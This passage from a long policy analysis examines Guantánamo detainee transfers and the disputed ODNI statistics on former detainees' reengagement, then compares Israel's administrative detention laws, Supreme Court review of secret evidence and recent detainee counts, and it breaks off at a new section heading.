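A detainee cleared for transfer still needs a country to take him. The order rules out release into the United States, and in 2015 Congress also barred transfers to Yemen, Libya, Somalia and Syria. American diplomats must find a government willing to accept him and obtain its assurances about security and humane treatment. The Secretary of Defense must then approve the transfer and notify Congress 30 days in advance.

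These steps can delay a man's release by years. The board cleared Abdul Latif Nasser, a Moroccan, in July 2016. On 28 December, Morocco agreed in writing to take him, which Reprieve calculates was eight days too late to complete the notice period before Trump took office. A federal court held that it could not order his release based on the board's decision. He returned to Morocco in July 2021.

Tawfiq al-Bihani, Ghaleb's brother, waited even longer. He was one of the 30 Yemenis in conditional detention, and according to Michigan Public he was cleared in 2010. The military twice prepared him to leave and measured him for release clothing, but he remained until the transfer to Oman in January 2025.

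A guilty plea could get a detainee out of Guantánamo sooner than clearance by the review board. Mohammed Farik bin Amin and Mohammed Nazir bin Lep, two of the three men charged in January 2021, pleaded guilty and gave information against a man accused over an attack in Bali. The Pentagon announced their transfer in December 2024, according to JURIST's *US Department of Defense to transfer two Guantanamo Bay prisoners* (2024). Al-Hela had not been charged, and the board had cleared him in June 2021, but he left a month after them.

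Detainees who are transferred are not always freed. According to Worthington, 13 of the 38 men cleared under Obama went to the United Arab Emirates, which kept them in prison. In 2021 it forced the Yemenis among them to return to Yemen, where some disappeared.

### The 15 men who remain

The prison's population has not changed since the Oman transfer. ThePrint reported in January 2025 that three of the remaining 15 men were eligible for transfer and three for review by the board. The other nine have been convicted or face charges in the military commission system. In September 2026 the Washington Examiner still reported 15 men, three of them eligible for transfer.

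The three awaiting review are Abu Zubaydah, Muhammad Rahim and Abu Faraj al-Libi, a Libyan accused of planning operations for al-Qaeda. The board last refused to approve Abu Zubaydah's release in June 2023, almost two years after hearing his case. At a hearing on 17 September 2026, his lawyer, Annika Conrad, said that he rejected extremism and would accept continuous monitoring. She also said the chief military prosecutor now thought charges against him were unlikely. The board did not rule that day.

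Amnesty International USA's *Action Guide* (2026) names the three cleared men as Duran, Ismael Bakush and Muieen Abd al-Sattar, and says all three need resettlement in a third country. The board heard Duran's case in July 2021 and, according to Worthington's list, cleared him that November. The Center for Constitutional Rights' *Faces of Guantánamo* (2026) says he is willing to go to any country where he can live quietly with his family. The board cleared Bakush, a Libyan in his late fifties, in September 2022, as Worthington (2022) reported in *Libyan "Forever Prisoner" Ismael Ali Bakush Approved for Release from Guantánamo*.

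Al-Sattar, a member of the Rohingya minority, is the most disputed of the three. He is not among the 64 men whose cases the board heard, because the 2009 task force had already approved him. Welborn (2026), in *Gitmo Parole Board Greenlights Release of 3 'Forever Prisoners'*, republished part of an investigation that nevertheless treats the clearances as recent and reckless. The investigation quotes a 2008 military file according to which al-Sattar preached about killing all Americans and threatened to cut off a guard's head.

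The task force had access to disciplinary records as well as intelligence, so its members could weigh such threats when they assessed him. They had to agree only that security measures in another country could contain any danger he posed, not that he was harmless. More than 16 years later, the government has still not sent him to a country that would provide those measures.

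## Disputed figures on what released detainees did

Officials deciding whether to send al-Sattar abroad can look at the record of earlier releases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, counts the former detainees it believes have taken part in terrorism since leaving Guantánamo, which the government calls reengagement. ODNI's *Summary of the Reengagement of Detainees Formerly Held at Guantanamo Bay, Cuba*, which the director declassified in June 2025, gives the latest available figures. They stop at 1 October 2024, although the law requires an update at least once a year, and leave out the 15 men who left over the next few months, including the 11 Yemenis who went to Oman.

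| | Left before 22 January 2009 | Left after that date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men transferred | 532 | 207 | 739 |
| Confirmed of reengaging | 122 (22.9%) | 15 (7.2%) | 137 (18.5%) |
| Suspected of reengaging | 79 (14.8%) | 18 (8.7%) | 97 (13.1%) |
| Neither | 331 (62.2%) | 174 (84.1%) | 505 (68.3%) |

The dividing date is the day President Obama ordered a review of everyone still at the prison.

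### What "confirmed" and "suspected" mean

ODNI counts a former detainee as confirmed when "a preponderance of information" identifies him as directly involved in terrorist activities. The information must be either biometric, such as fingerprints or a conclusive photographic match, or "reliable, verified, or well-corroborated intelligence reporting". It counts him as suspected if "plausible, but unverified, or single-source reporting" indicates his direct involvement.

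Terrorist activities include being an active member of a terrorist organisation, planning or carrying out attacks, raising money, recruiting, and moving people or materiel. Former detainees are not counted for talking to old associates about innocent matters, writing anti-American books or making propaganda statements.

Habeas judges also use a preponderance standard, but they hear from the detainee's lawyers. For these figures, the intelligence agencies apply the standard themselves, and nobody represents the former detainee. They can list a man as "suspected" on the word of one informant, the kind of evidence Judge Leon found too weak to justify holding five of the men from Bosnia.

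Adding the confirmed and suspected cases gives 234 of 739, or 31.7%, which can be reported as nearly one third of released detainees having gone back to terrorism. News reports have combined the two categories for years. WFAE radio's *Percent Of Detainees Who Return To Terrorism After Release Edges Up* (2012) gave the total as almost 28%, though it explained that some of the men were only suspected. By 2015, lawmakers were routinely citing nearly 30%, according to the security news site HSToday.

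Todd Breasseale, a Pentagon spokesman on detainee policy, objected to the practice in an email to a journalist in March 2012. He called the total an "odd 27-28% number" and compared the suspected list to an "early watch" system, in which a report leads to further review. He wrote that someone on the list "could very possibly NOT be engaged" in anything that threatened American security. Denbeaux, Taylor and colleagues (2012), in *National Security Deserves Better*, treat the email as an admission that only the confirmed rate is meaningful. That goes too far, since some of the suspicions are presumably correct. If half were correct, the 2024 rate would be about 25%.

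Both rates include men who have since died or been imprisoned, so neither measures the current threat. Of the 137 men in the confirmed count, 39 are dead, 23 are in foreign custody and 75 are at large.

### The count from 2011 to 2024

The figures below come from ODNI's reports. HSToday reported those for 2015 and 2020. For 2016, the number of confirmed cases comes from a Judicial Watch article, and the overall total comes from Long War Journal's *Estimated number of Guantanamo recidivists continues to rise* (2016).

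| Data to | Transferred | Confirmed | Suspected | Confirmed rate | Combined rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | 599 | 95 | 72 | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| January 2015 | 647 | 116 | 69 | 17.9% | 28.6% |
| January 2016 | 676 | 118 | 86 | 17.5% | 30.2% |
| August 2020 | 729 | 125 | 104 | 17.1% | 31.4% |
| October 2021 | 730 | 135 | 97 | 18.5% | 31.8% |
| October 2022 | 733 | 136 | 98 | 18.6% | 31.9% |
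| October 2024 | 739 | 137 | 97 | 18.5% | 31.7% |

Confirmed cases rose by 42 over the period, and 30 of those were among the 532 men who had left before January 2009. The confirmed share of that group rose from 17.3% in ODNI's 2011 figures to 22.9%, either because more of the men joined armed groups or because the agencies learned more about what they had already done. The published summaries do not separate the two.

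Only one man left the prison between August 2020 and October 2021, yet confirmed cases rose by ten while suspected cases fell by seven, probably mostly because suspected cases were reclassified as confirmed. In 2020 the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, had already counted 130 confirmed cases, while the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) counted 125. In 2024 the DIA counted 140 confirmed and 95 suspected cases. Its total of 235 was one higher than ODNI's, so the agencies largely agree on how many men to list but disagree about how strong the evidence is against a few of them.

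ODNI also changed its description of terrorist activity. Its report for October 2022 includes "active membership in a terrorist organization" among the examples, while its report for October 2021 does not. This could have added many cases, but the confirmed total rose by only one. Officials may already have been counting members. *New GTMO Recidivism Report* (Poplin 2016) identifies an earlier newly confirmed case as Ibrahim al-Qosi, who had been bin Laden's cook and driver. He went to Sudan in 2012 and later appeared in a propaganda video for al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen. Propaganda alone did not count, so officials either knew more about him or treated membership as enough.

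### The names that Seton Hall checked

The early figures, from the Pentagon, were much less reliable. In July 2007 it announced that at least 30 former detainees had taken part in militant activities, the number Justice Scalia repeated in his *Boumediene* dissent. In the same statement, the Pentagon admitted that the government did not generally track men after they left. It mentioned dozens of cases of militant activity, anti-American propaganda or "other activities", and its examples included the Tipton Three and five Uighurs living in Albania.

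The Tipton Three are British men who described their detention for a film, *The Road to Guantánamo*. One of them is the Shafiq Rasul named in *Rasul v. Bush*. One of the Uighurs wrote a newspaper article urging American lawmakers to protect habeas corpus. The director of the Uighurs' refugee camp called them "the best guys in the place".

In January 2009 the Pentagon raised its total to 61, with 18 confirmed and 43 suspected. Two days later, researchers at Seton Hall replied with a study comparing the government's statements over several years. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's summary of the study, the Pentagon had given no names, dates, places or acts to support the new figure, and its shifting totals had included the Tipton Three and the Uighurs. It is unclear from the 2007 statement whether those men were among the 30. The official definition has excluded propaganda since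 April 2009, so the criticism about including these men applies to later figures only if officials never removed the old entries, which outsiders cannot check without names.

The Pentagon claimed 74 cases that April and named 29 of them. Seton Hall published another study in June, and the 2012 study went through the names again, comparing them with the Pentagon's list of everyone it had held at Guantánamo. Several did not match. Maulavi Abdul Ghaffar, a Taliban commander, died in a raid in September 2004, when both of the listed detainees with similar names were still in prison. Mullah Shahzada is also missing from the list, but the government says that it held him under another name and that he claimed to be a rug merchant. Fighters who gave false names would not be listed under their real ones, so a missing name is weaker evidence of a mistake than Seton Hall suggests.

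Other changes are harder to explain. In 2007 the Pentagon said Abdul Rahman Noor was fighting American forces again, but by 2009 it had dropped him from the list without comment. It also downgraded Ghaffar and two others from confirmed to suspected, although Ghaffar and one of the others were already dead. Ibrahim Sen remained on the confirmed list after a Turkish court acquitted him of leading an al-Qaeda cell. The Pentagon published no reason for disregarding the acquittal, though it does not prove that Sen was uninvolved, since criminal courts require more than a preponderance of the evidence.

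A later case raises a similar doubt. VICE News thought one man newly counted in September 2014 was almost certainly Moazzam Begg, whom British police had arrested that February. Prosecutors dropped the charges against him that October.

Mark Denbeaux, the detainees' lawyer who led the studies, told Fisher (2009) that the government had to "find some bad guys", even if it had to invent them. The errors look more like careless record-keeping, because some of the named cases were real and very serious. Abdallah al-Ajmi returned to Kuwait in November 2005 and within three years killed numerous Iraqis in a suicide bombing in Mosul. *Inflating the Guantánamo Threat* (2009), a sceptical opinion article in The New York Times, opened by conceding that two men might be the best arguments against releasing detainees: Abdullah Ghulam Rasoul, who was directing Taliban operations in southern Afghanistan,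 and Said Ali al-Shihri, a leader of al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen.

### A count by name

By 2012 the government had publicly named only 31 people as having reengaged, while ODNI's total was 167. Denbeaux and his colleagues tried to build a fuller list. They took the names of all 779 prisoners from a New York Times database, searched the internet for those who had left, and coded the information on each man as positive, negative or neutral. They found public information on 208 of about 600 men, including 16 who had apparently reengaged but whom the government had not named.

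That makes 47 names, or about 8% of the men released, compared with ODNI's combined rate of 28%. The researchers were not neutral, but they added cases to the list, which did not help their side of the argument. Their method can miss a great deal. They found no trace of the other 392 men, and a man who quietly joins an insurgency may be as hard to find online as one who returns to farming. The 8% could also be too high in one respect, because it includes names that Seton Hall itself disputes, such as Sen's. The gap between 8% and 28% could come from sound secret intelligence, weak secret intelligence or both.

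The search also found information, which ODNI does not publish, about men who had rebuilt their lives. Taj Mohammed worked as a translator for American soldiers in Afghanistan. Four Uighurs, including Huzaifa Parhat, looked after a golf course in Bermuda. Of ten men who had returned to Kuwait, the nine besides Al-Ajmi were married and almost all had found work. An Afghan named Alif Khan had to leave his home and family after he refused an invitation to join the Taliban and they threatened to kill him.

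### Why the rate is lower after 2009

The two groups differ in how long their members have been out, who was in them, where they went and under what conditions, so more careful selection by officials may not fully explain the fall from 22.9% to 7.2%.

Reengagement takes time to appear and be reported. A government review in February 2010 found that about two and a half years passed between a man's departure and the first report of his reengagement. The earlier group has therefore had more time to enter the count, so it is fairer to compare the two groups after similar periods. At the end of 2011, when everyone in the earlier group had been out for almost three years or more, 17.3% were confirmed to have reengaged. By October 2021, all but two of the 198 men in the later group had been out for more than four and a half years, and 7.1% were confirmed, so extra time cannot account for most of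 the gap.

The men released later came from a population that some politicians considered far more dangerous. In May 2009 the former vice president Dick Cheney called the roughly 245 men still at Guantánamo "the worst of the worst" and predicted that perhaps 50 or 60% would return to terrorism. By October 2024, 207 had left, of whom 33 were confirmed or suspected of reengaging. Even if every man who had not left would also have reengaged, the total would be under 30% of the original group.

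Reviewing officials kept back the men they considered most dangerous, so those 207 men were not a random sample of the prison's population. This selection would lower the rate among those who left even if Cheney had been right about the rest. There was much less of it before 2007. Denbeaux and his colleagues found that the timing of early releases followed nationality rather than the allegations against each man, and they treat the early group as roughly equivalent to a random one. That comparison is too generous, because nationality also determines whether a man returns to a country at war.

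Destination probably explains some of the difference. ODNI believes that transfers to unstable countries, or to those with continuing conflicts, carry a higher risk. By 2012, 202 detainees had returned to Afghanistan, nearly all of them before 2009, while many of the later group were Yemenis who went to third countries. The named cases only partly fit this explanation. Seton Hall's list includes 15 of the 202 Afghan returnees, or 7%, but five of the seven men sent to Russia. Seton Hall doubts that attacks inside Russia should count, because the victims were neither Americans nor their allies in Afghanistan. A bombed gas pipeline in Russia is clearly relevant to how dangerous the men were, but less relevant to the American legal case for detention, which rests on the conflict with al-Qaeda and the Taliban.

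Since January 2009, every transfer agreement has included security assurances, such as monitoring or travel limits. ODNI assesses that enforcing them has "probably" deterred many men from reengaging. Earlier agreements also had conditions, but governments did not always keep them. According to a 2012 congressional report, Russia agreed to prosecute the seven men transferred to it and keep them in prison until American involvement in Afghanistan ended, but did neither until after a 2005 pipeline attack. Some later agreements amounted to more detention. The Emirates imprisoned the men who arrived there under Obama, which left them little opportunity to reengage.

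Better selection, tighter conditions and safer destinations may all have lowered the rate, but ODNI publishes too little to separate their effects. That would require each man's nationality, age, destination and departure date. The later group also includes men whom judges ordered the government to free. ODNI says some of them are among the confirmed and suspected cases, but does not say how many. Nobody outside government can therefore compare the courts' choices with the executive's, so Scalia's prediction that judges would release dangerous men remains untested.

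### Return, or first involvement?

The word "reengagement" implies that a man was engaged in terrorism before his capture. This is well established for some detainees, such as Abdullah Mehsud, who the Pentagon learned after his release had been associated with the Taliban since his teens. For others it is disputed. In *The Meaning of "Battlefield"*, Denbeaux, Denbeaux and colleagues (2007) examined 516 unclassified summaries of the evidence against detainees and found that only one alleged capture by American forces on a battlefield. This means that the government had often relied on other people's accounts of who the prisoners were. It does not show that the other detainees were innocent, since Pakistani or Afghan forces could have captured real al-Qaeda members.

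If the military imprisoned a man by mistake and he then joined al-Qaeda out of anger, the statistics would list him as having returned to terrorism. His case would seem to support holding people longer, even though detention had helped to create the danger. Some former detainees did use their treatment to win support. Shahzada reportedly recruited fighters with stories of mistreatment at Guantánamo, although by the government's account he had not been innocent. To measure any radicalising effect, researchers would have to compare detainees with similar men who were never detained, and ODNI's figures include no such group.

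Some men who suffered the worst treatment in detention did not turn to violence. Mohamedou Ould Slahi's captors tortured him at Guantánamo. Mark Fallon, who helped lead the Pentagon task force building cases against detainees, was told that Slahi was an al-Qaeda member who had met the September 11 hijackers. In *Guantánamo's 'Betrayal of Our Values' Has a Human Face*, Fallon describes meeting him again in April 2026 in the Netherlands, where Slahi now lives. Slahi greeted him at the airport with a welcome sign. One case cannot show how common this outcome is, but it shows that neither a grave allegation nor abuse in custody makes later violence inevitable.

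### What holding 100 men would prevent

The rates can be turned into a rough estimate of what continued detention achieves. Suppose the government is considering 100 men who resemble those transferred after January 2009. If it sends them abroad on similar terms, about 7 will later be confirmed as reengaging and about 9 suspected:

100 × 7.2% ≈ 7 confirmed

100 × 8.7% ≈ 9 suspected

100 − 16 = 84 with no recorded return

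If the government holds all 100, it will be holding at least 84 men who would have had no recorded return after release. That number rises towards 93 if most of the suspicions are wrong. For each extra year they are held, those 84 men lose a combined 84 years of freedom. At the earlier group's rates, about 62 of the 100 men would have had no recorded return.

Some of these 84 men may have stayed peaceful only because of monitoring abroad or because a foreign government kept them in prison, so not all of them are false positives in the strict sense. Officials also cannot infer much from the example about the three men whose release the review board has repeatedly refused to approve, because the later group consists largely of men officials were willing to release.

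The calculation also gives every recorded case the same weight. Someone who carried money for the Taliban counts as one confirmed case, and so does al-Ajmi, whose bombing killed many people. Suppose that just one of the 7 confirmed men would commit an attack like his. Better statistics would make the choice clearer but could not settle it, because some people would accept the detention of the other 99 to prevent the attack, while others would say that no state may imprison so many people for what one of them might do.

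The recorded rate must also miss some cases, because former detainees who join an armed group have good reason to hide it. If the agencies detect only half of those who reengage, and all the cases they now suspect are real, the true rate would be 32 in 100. For every 100 men it held, the government would then be stopping 32 from returning to violence and detaining 68 who would not have done so.

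## Israeli administrative detention and its review by judges

The American figures cover 739 men who left one prison over more than two decades. In November 2026 Israel was holding about four times that number in administrative detention at once. Israeli judges are supposed to assess whether each detainee is dangerous, which is the kind of test Abdul Razak Ali's lawyers wanted courts in Washington to apply. Israel's experience gives some idea of how such a test works when the evidence is secret.

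### Three laws

Israel detains people without trial under three laws, and which law it uses depends mainly on where the person comes from. The table mostly follows *Lifting the Veil of Secrecy* by Krebs (2012), a former legal adviser to the president of Israel's Supreme Court.

| | West Bank: military order | Israel: emergency powers law of 1979 | Mainly Gaza: unlawful combatants law of 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
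| Who signs | The regional military commander | The defence minister, who may not delegate | The chief of staff, or a major general acting for him |
| Test | Reasonable grounds to believe that the security of the area or the public requires detention | Detention protects state security or public safety | The person took part in hostilities against Israel, or belongs to a force that does, and release would harm state security |
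| Longest order | Six months | Six months | No limit |
| Renewal | Six months at a time, without limit | Six months at a time, without limit | None needed |
| First review | Military judge, within eight days | Civilian judge, within 48 hours | Civilian judge, within 14 days before the wartime changes |
| Later reviews | Within eight days of each renewal | Every three months | Every six months |

Israel's power of administrative detention comes from emergency regulations of 1945, which let military commanders detain people on broad security grounds. The British authorities used them mainly against Jewish underground groups. Israel kept the regulations in 1948. The Knesset, its parliament, condemned them in 1951 as "unsuitable for a democratic society", but did not replace the detention power until 1979.

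In *Preventive Detention for National Security Purposes in Israel*, Saar and Wahlhaus (2018) explain that the 1979 law moved the power to detain from the military to a civilian minister and required a judge to review each detention. The law applies only during a state of emergency, which Israel has had since its founding. In the West Bank, which Israel has occupied since 1967, the military kept the power to detain.

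The eight-day limit for the West Bank appears in the Israeli military's *Order Regarding Administrative Detentions* (2007). *Chapter G*, the military's English text of parts of the later Military Order 1651, also contains a stricter timetable, which requires review by a judge within 96 hours and a new review every three months. But the order makes that timetable conditional on another provision, and recent cases seem closer to the eight-day rule.

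The main wartime changes affected people from Gaza. In December 2023 the Knesset amended the 2002 law so that the military could hold someone for 45 days before issuing an order and up to 75 days before a judge reviewed it. The authorities could also deny a detainee access to a lawyer for months, up from a limit of 21 days. The Knesset passed these changes as temporary measures, then renewed and modified them. It had created special powers for "wide-scale hostilities" once before, in 2008, but they expired unused two years later.

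Relatives can petition the Supreme Court for habeas corpus without waiting for the ordinary review. A lawyer at HaMoked told Verfassungsblog (2026) that she had filed more than 60 such petitions for Gaza detainees and had never met a client. In every case the authorities released the person before the hearing, and the Court dismissed the petition because there was nothing left to decide. The petitions may well have helped these detainees, but they produced no ruling on whether the military had been entitled to hold them, so the next family had to start again.

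### One order from arrest to renewal

A West Bank case usually begins with a file from the Israel Security Agency (ISA), the domestic intelligence service also known as Shin Bet. The file may contain informants' reports, intercepted calls and material from earlier interrogations. The regional commander reads the agency's recommendation and signs the detention order, and the detainee need not be present. Before the order is signed, a more junior commander can hold someone for up to 96 hours.

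Israeli soldiers stopped the journalist Hatem Hamdan at a checkpoint near Ramallah on 5 February 2026. His family did not know where he was until an Israeli commander contacted his brother several hours later. Hamdan told CPJ that he first appeared before the Ofer Military Court, by video, about a week after his arrest. On 18 February the court upheld a four-month detention order, counted from the arrest.

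At such a hearing, the detainee and their lawyer can address the judge, but they normally know only a brief summary of the allegations. The judge then examines the secret file and questions the state's representatives without the detainee or lawyer present. The judge, who need not follow the ordinary rules of evidence, can approve, shorten or cancel the order. Either side can appeal to the Military Court of Appeals, and the detainee can then petition the Supreme Court, where three justices review the evidence afresh.

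Before an order expires, the commander can sign another if he still has reasonable grounds. Hamdan had a second video hearing, and the authorities renewed his detention for four more months. He went home on 1 October, a few days before the second order was due to end.

Hamdan says the authorities told him he was a threat because of an earlier detention. In December 2023 Israel had put him in administrative detention for eight months, also without a trial. If his account is accurate, the state used one untested suspicion to support another. He also says no lawyer visited him during the 2026 detention. The military did not answer CPJ's questions about specific allegations, so the only public explanation for his detention is his own.

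### What the Supreme Court requires

The Supreme Court has restricted detention much more than the wording of the orders suggests. It has held that detention must prevent future harm rather than punish past acts, and that the danger must come from the detainee personally. The state may detain someone only when neither a criminal trial nor a milder measure would avert the danger.

In 1982 the Court applied these rules to a man named Kawasma. A criminal court had acquitted him, the state had appealed, and the defence minister had ordered his detention to keep him in custody until the appeal. The justices freed him and warned that the minister should not be a "rubber stamp" for the security agency.

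The rule of last resort has been harder to enforce. In *Agbar v. IDF Commander in Judaea and Samaria*, the Israeli Supreme Court wrote that the state should make every effort to bring a detainee to a criminal trial, but it found the evidence serious enough to deny the petition. In 55% of the West Bank cases Krebs examined, the state had ordered detention soon after the person finished a long prison sentence. A conviction can be good evidence that someone is dangerous, but detention straight after a sentence comes close to extending it, and the Court has said that such detention should be rare.

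The Supreme Court has been firmer about access to a judge. During a large military operation in the West Bank in 2002, the army issued orders that let officers hold people for 12 or 18 days without judicial review. In *Marab v. IDF Commander in the West Bank* the Court declared these orders void, but suspended its ruling for six months so that the army could reorganise.

### Bargaining chips and unlawful combatants

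Israel also held a group of Lebanese men without claiming that they were dangerous. It wanted to exchange them for Ron Arad, an Israeli airman missing in Lebanon. In 1997 the Supreme Court allowed this by two votes to one, accepting that recovering a captive was a matter of state security. A larger panel reversed the decision in April 2000, holding that the 1979 law permits detention only of a person who is himself a threat. Israel released some of the men but held two others until it reached a deal with the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah in 2004.

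The Knesset responded with the unlawful combatants law of 2002. Its wording is close to the American membership rule, because judges must presume that releasing a member of a hostile force would harm state security. They must also accept the defence minister's decision that a force is hostile.

In June 2008 the Supreme Court upheld the law but interpreted it against its plain wording. The justices held that the state must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the detainee's own actions made him a threat, and that association with a terrorist organisation was not enough. The D.C. Circuit refused to require anything like this at Guantánamo, so on paper a detainee from Gaza has better protection than Ali or al-Hela had. The Israeli court nevertheless upheld the detention of the men who brought the case.

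Later that year, one of the justices found that another detainee's organisation was not an active terrorist group, so the 2002 law did not cover him. The justice gave the state 21 days to consider detaining the man under the 1979 law instead.

### 322 cases and no release order

Legal scholars in Israel and abroad praised the Court's review as robust, mostly based on a few famous judgments. Krebs collected all the decisions she could find from 2000 to 2010, including hundreds of unpublished ones. She left out the bargaining chips ruling because it did not depend on whether anyone was dangerous.

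| Outcome | West Bank order | 1979 law | 2002 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detainee withdrew before the hearing | 102 | 0 | 0 |
| Detainee withdrew after the hearing | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Court dismissed the case | 125 | 9 | 26 |
| Court granted it, at least in part | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | 282 | 13 | 27 |

The Court did not order a release or openly reject the secret evidence in any of these 322 cases. One of the two successful West Bank petitions, *Marab*, freed no one. The military filed the other and persuaded the justices to reverse a military appeals court's decision to release a detainee. Under the 1979 law, the Court shortened two detention orders and accepted legal arguments in two more cases.

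Most of the West Bank decisions were also very short. Of the 127 cases that ended in a judgment, 89 had decisions of six lines or fewer. In two-thirds of the 180 cases that reached a hearing, the Court did not mention how long the person had been detained, although it had said that the case for release grows stronger with time.

Military judges and state lawyers may already have removed most of the bad cases, but to explain a complete absence of releases they would have had to remove nearly all of them. Suppose, hypothetically, that only 2% of the 165 people whose own cases the Court decided should have gone free, and that the justices recognised every such case. The chance of seeing no release at all would be:

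0.98^165 ≈ 0.036, or less than 4%

So either the earlier checks were almost perfect, or the justices missed errors, or the weakest cases ended before judgment. Krebs had no access to the secret files, so she could not tell how many detentions were mistaken. But she found evidence for the last two explanations in interviews with 17 people involved in the process, including justices, state attorneys, security agency advisers, defence lawyers and former detainees.

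### Settlements before judgment

More than half of the West Bank petitioners withdrew their petitions. The interviews suggest that many had filed mainly to start a negotiation. A petition prompts the agency to reconsider the file. If the agency still wants to hold the person, a state attorney assesses whether the case is strong enough to defend. The attorney may press the agency to settle, often by agreeing not to renew the order. One defence lawyer said that negotiation was the only way he had ever got a client released.

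The justices, too, brokered agreements in 17 of the 180 West Bank cases they heard. In 23 others they made a specific recommendation, such as that the army not renew the order without new material. The Court therefore had more influence than the absence of releases implies.

It is uncertain how much more detainees gain from settlements. The agency's advisers told Krebs that many settlements matched what the agency already intended to do, and she has no count of people released earlier because of one. Detainees also negotiate without knowing how strong the secret file is. Another defence lawyer pointed out that if the agency agrees to free someone when the current order ends, its case is probably weak and the person should be released immediately. Judgments in these cases would be the most useful to later detainees, but no judgment is written when a case settles.

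### Can a judge replace a defence lawyer?

In Israel, only the judge sees the secret evidence. The Court said in *Agbar* that a judge should therefore act as a "temporary defence counsel" while examining the file. At Guantánamo, lawyers with security clearances can read most of the secret evidence, and British courts use special advocates.

The legal scholars Matthew Waxman and Daphne Barak-Erez, who later joined Israel's Supreme Court, argued that this system may be better at finding the truth. Israeli judges investigate actively and see many similar files, so they could notice that an informant had been wrong before. Israeli justices also question security officials face to face, while American judges usually have only the written reports and must presume that officials recorded them accurately. These are advantages if the judge has time to use them.

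The judge lacks the detainee's own knowledge. A defence lawyer told Krebs about a client who waited two years to learn that the allegation against him concerned a murder near his home. The client said he had nothing to do with it. When the lawyer raised this in court, the justices seemed surprised. The client was held under two more detention orders before his release. The lawyer may have misread the justices' reaction, but even a careful reading of the secret file would not have given them the client's side of the story.

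One justice said, "The judges cannot differ with the ISA story. How can I?" He had no defence lawyer to tell him that the alleged events never happened.

Familiarity between the justices and the state's representatives makes judicial review harder. The closed part of a Supreme Court hearing takes about 20 minutes, and the same state attorneys and agency officers appear repeatedly. One state attorney said that the closed hearings create "intimacy" between the justices and the state. Another admitted that "in some cases even I felt that it was too easy".

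Four of the five justices whom Krebs interviewed wanted Israel to introduce special advocates, and so did all the state attorneys. Seventeen interviews are a small sample, but the justices and state attorneys had no obvious reason to criticise a system in which the state always won and the justices held the power. Some of the defence lawyers opposed the idea because they feared it would make an unfair process look better without changing the results.

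Others in Israel have made similar criticisms. The Israel Democracy Institute compares the danger of secret evidence to the Dreyfus affair, in which France convicted an innocent army officer on material his lawyer had not seen. Bob reports in *Legal expert proposes state named lawyer review secret evidence* that Mordechai Kremnitzer, a leading criminal law scholar, asked a Knesset committee to let a special defence counsel read the classified file. But Aharon Barak, the Court's president at the time of *Marab*, called judicial involvement "a safeguard against arbitrariness", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post.

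Barak is right about some kinds of arbitrariness. A judge who reads the file can stop a commander from detaining someone for a plainly improper reason or with no evidence. But if the file is coherent but false, a judge working alone will probably approve the order.

### How many people Israel detains

How much attention a judge can give each file depends on the number of files. The early figures in the table come from Krebs and from Krebs (2016), in *The Secret Keepers*. The December 2023 figure comes from Michigan Public (2023), the December 2024 figure from B'Tselem, the July 2025 figure from the Israel Prison Service's *Response under the Freedom of Information Act regarding Palestinian Administrative Detainees* (2025), and the September 2025 figure from HaMoked. The most recent counts come from Arab News' *Israel holds 9,500 Palestinian prisoners as of March* (2026), WAFA's *Prisoners'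 groups* (2026) and Safa.

| Date | Administrative detainees | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| November 1989 | 1,794 | Prison service |
| December 2000 | 12 | Prison service |
| End of 2002 | More than 900 | Prison service |
| December 2010 | 204 | Prison service |
| 1 December 2023 | 2,873 | Prison service |
| End of December 2024 | 3,327 | Prison service |
| 25 July 2025 | 3,521 | Prison service |
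| September 2025 | 3,577 | Prison service |
| March 2026 | 3,442 | Palestinian prisoners' organisations |
| April 2026 | More than 3,532 | Palestinian prisoners' organisations |
| 25 November 2026 | About 3,100 | Asra Media Office, a Palestinian group |

The number of administrative detainees rises during uprisings and wars, and in the past it fell again afterwards. It peaked in 1989, during the first Palestinian uprising, and rose again in 2002, during the second. Since late 2023 it has been far above both levels. It has fallen somewhat during 2026, but the latest count is still about 15 times the figure for December 2010.

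The prison service also reported how long people had been detained. Its printed total for those held between six months and a year leaves out 53 minors, so the totals below are sums of the rows.

| Time in detention by 25 July 2025 | Adults | Minors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to six months | 896 | 96 | 992 |
| Six months to a year | 747 | 53 | 800 |
| One to two years | 1,502 | 11 | 1,513 |
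| Two years or more | 216 | 0 | 216 |
| Total | 3,361 | 160 | 3,521 |

Of these detainees, 1,729 (49%) had been held for more than a year. At six months per order, each must have received at least three orders. They were still being held when the prison service counted them, so the final figures will be higher.

These orders create a lot of work for judges. The Palestine Center for Prisoner Studies counted 460 administrative detention orders in November 2026, or about 21 for every working day, according to Safa's *مركز فلسطين* (2026). If each order received the 20 minutes of closed questioning that the Supreme Court allows, the questioning alone would take seven hours a day, not counting time to read the files. When there were only a few hundred detainees, one of the security agency's advisers told Krebs that mass use of detention harms the quality of the agency's work.

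At the end of 2025, Israel held more administrative detainees affiliated with Fatah, the party that leads the Palestinian Authority, than with Hamas. Prison service data published in Annahar's *Israeli prison service releases 2025 data on Palestinian and Arab prisoners* (2026) list 1,796 adults affiliated with Fatah and 766 with Hamas. Fatah has armed members as well as officials and ordinary supporters, so it is hard to tell from affiliation alone why Israel considers a particular Fatah detainee dangerous.

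The Israel Prison Service also held 100 people as unlawful combatants at the end of October 2023 and 2,464 at the end of July 2025. Safa reported 1,419 in November 2026. That figure includes people from Lebanon and Syria but excludes some Gaza detainees in military camps.

Much of the fall came in October 2025, when Israel exchanged prisoners for hostages held by Hamas. According to B'Tselem, the number of Gazans in the prison service's custody on security grounds dropped from 2,931 in September to 1,415 in October. A government may knowingly release dangerous people to save hostages, so the exchange does not prove that these detainees were harmless or that Israel had held them as bargaining chips. It does show a limit of the 2000 ruling, because the Court cannot stop the government from trading people it detained on other grounds, even though it can forbid detention whose only purpose is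 a trade.

### The end of orders against settlers

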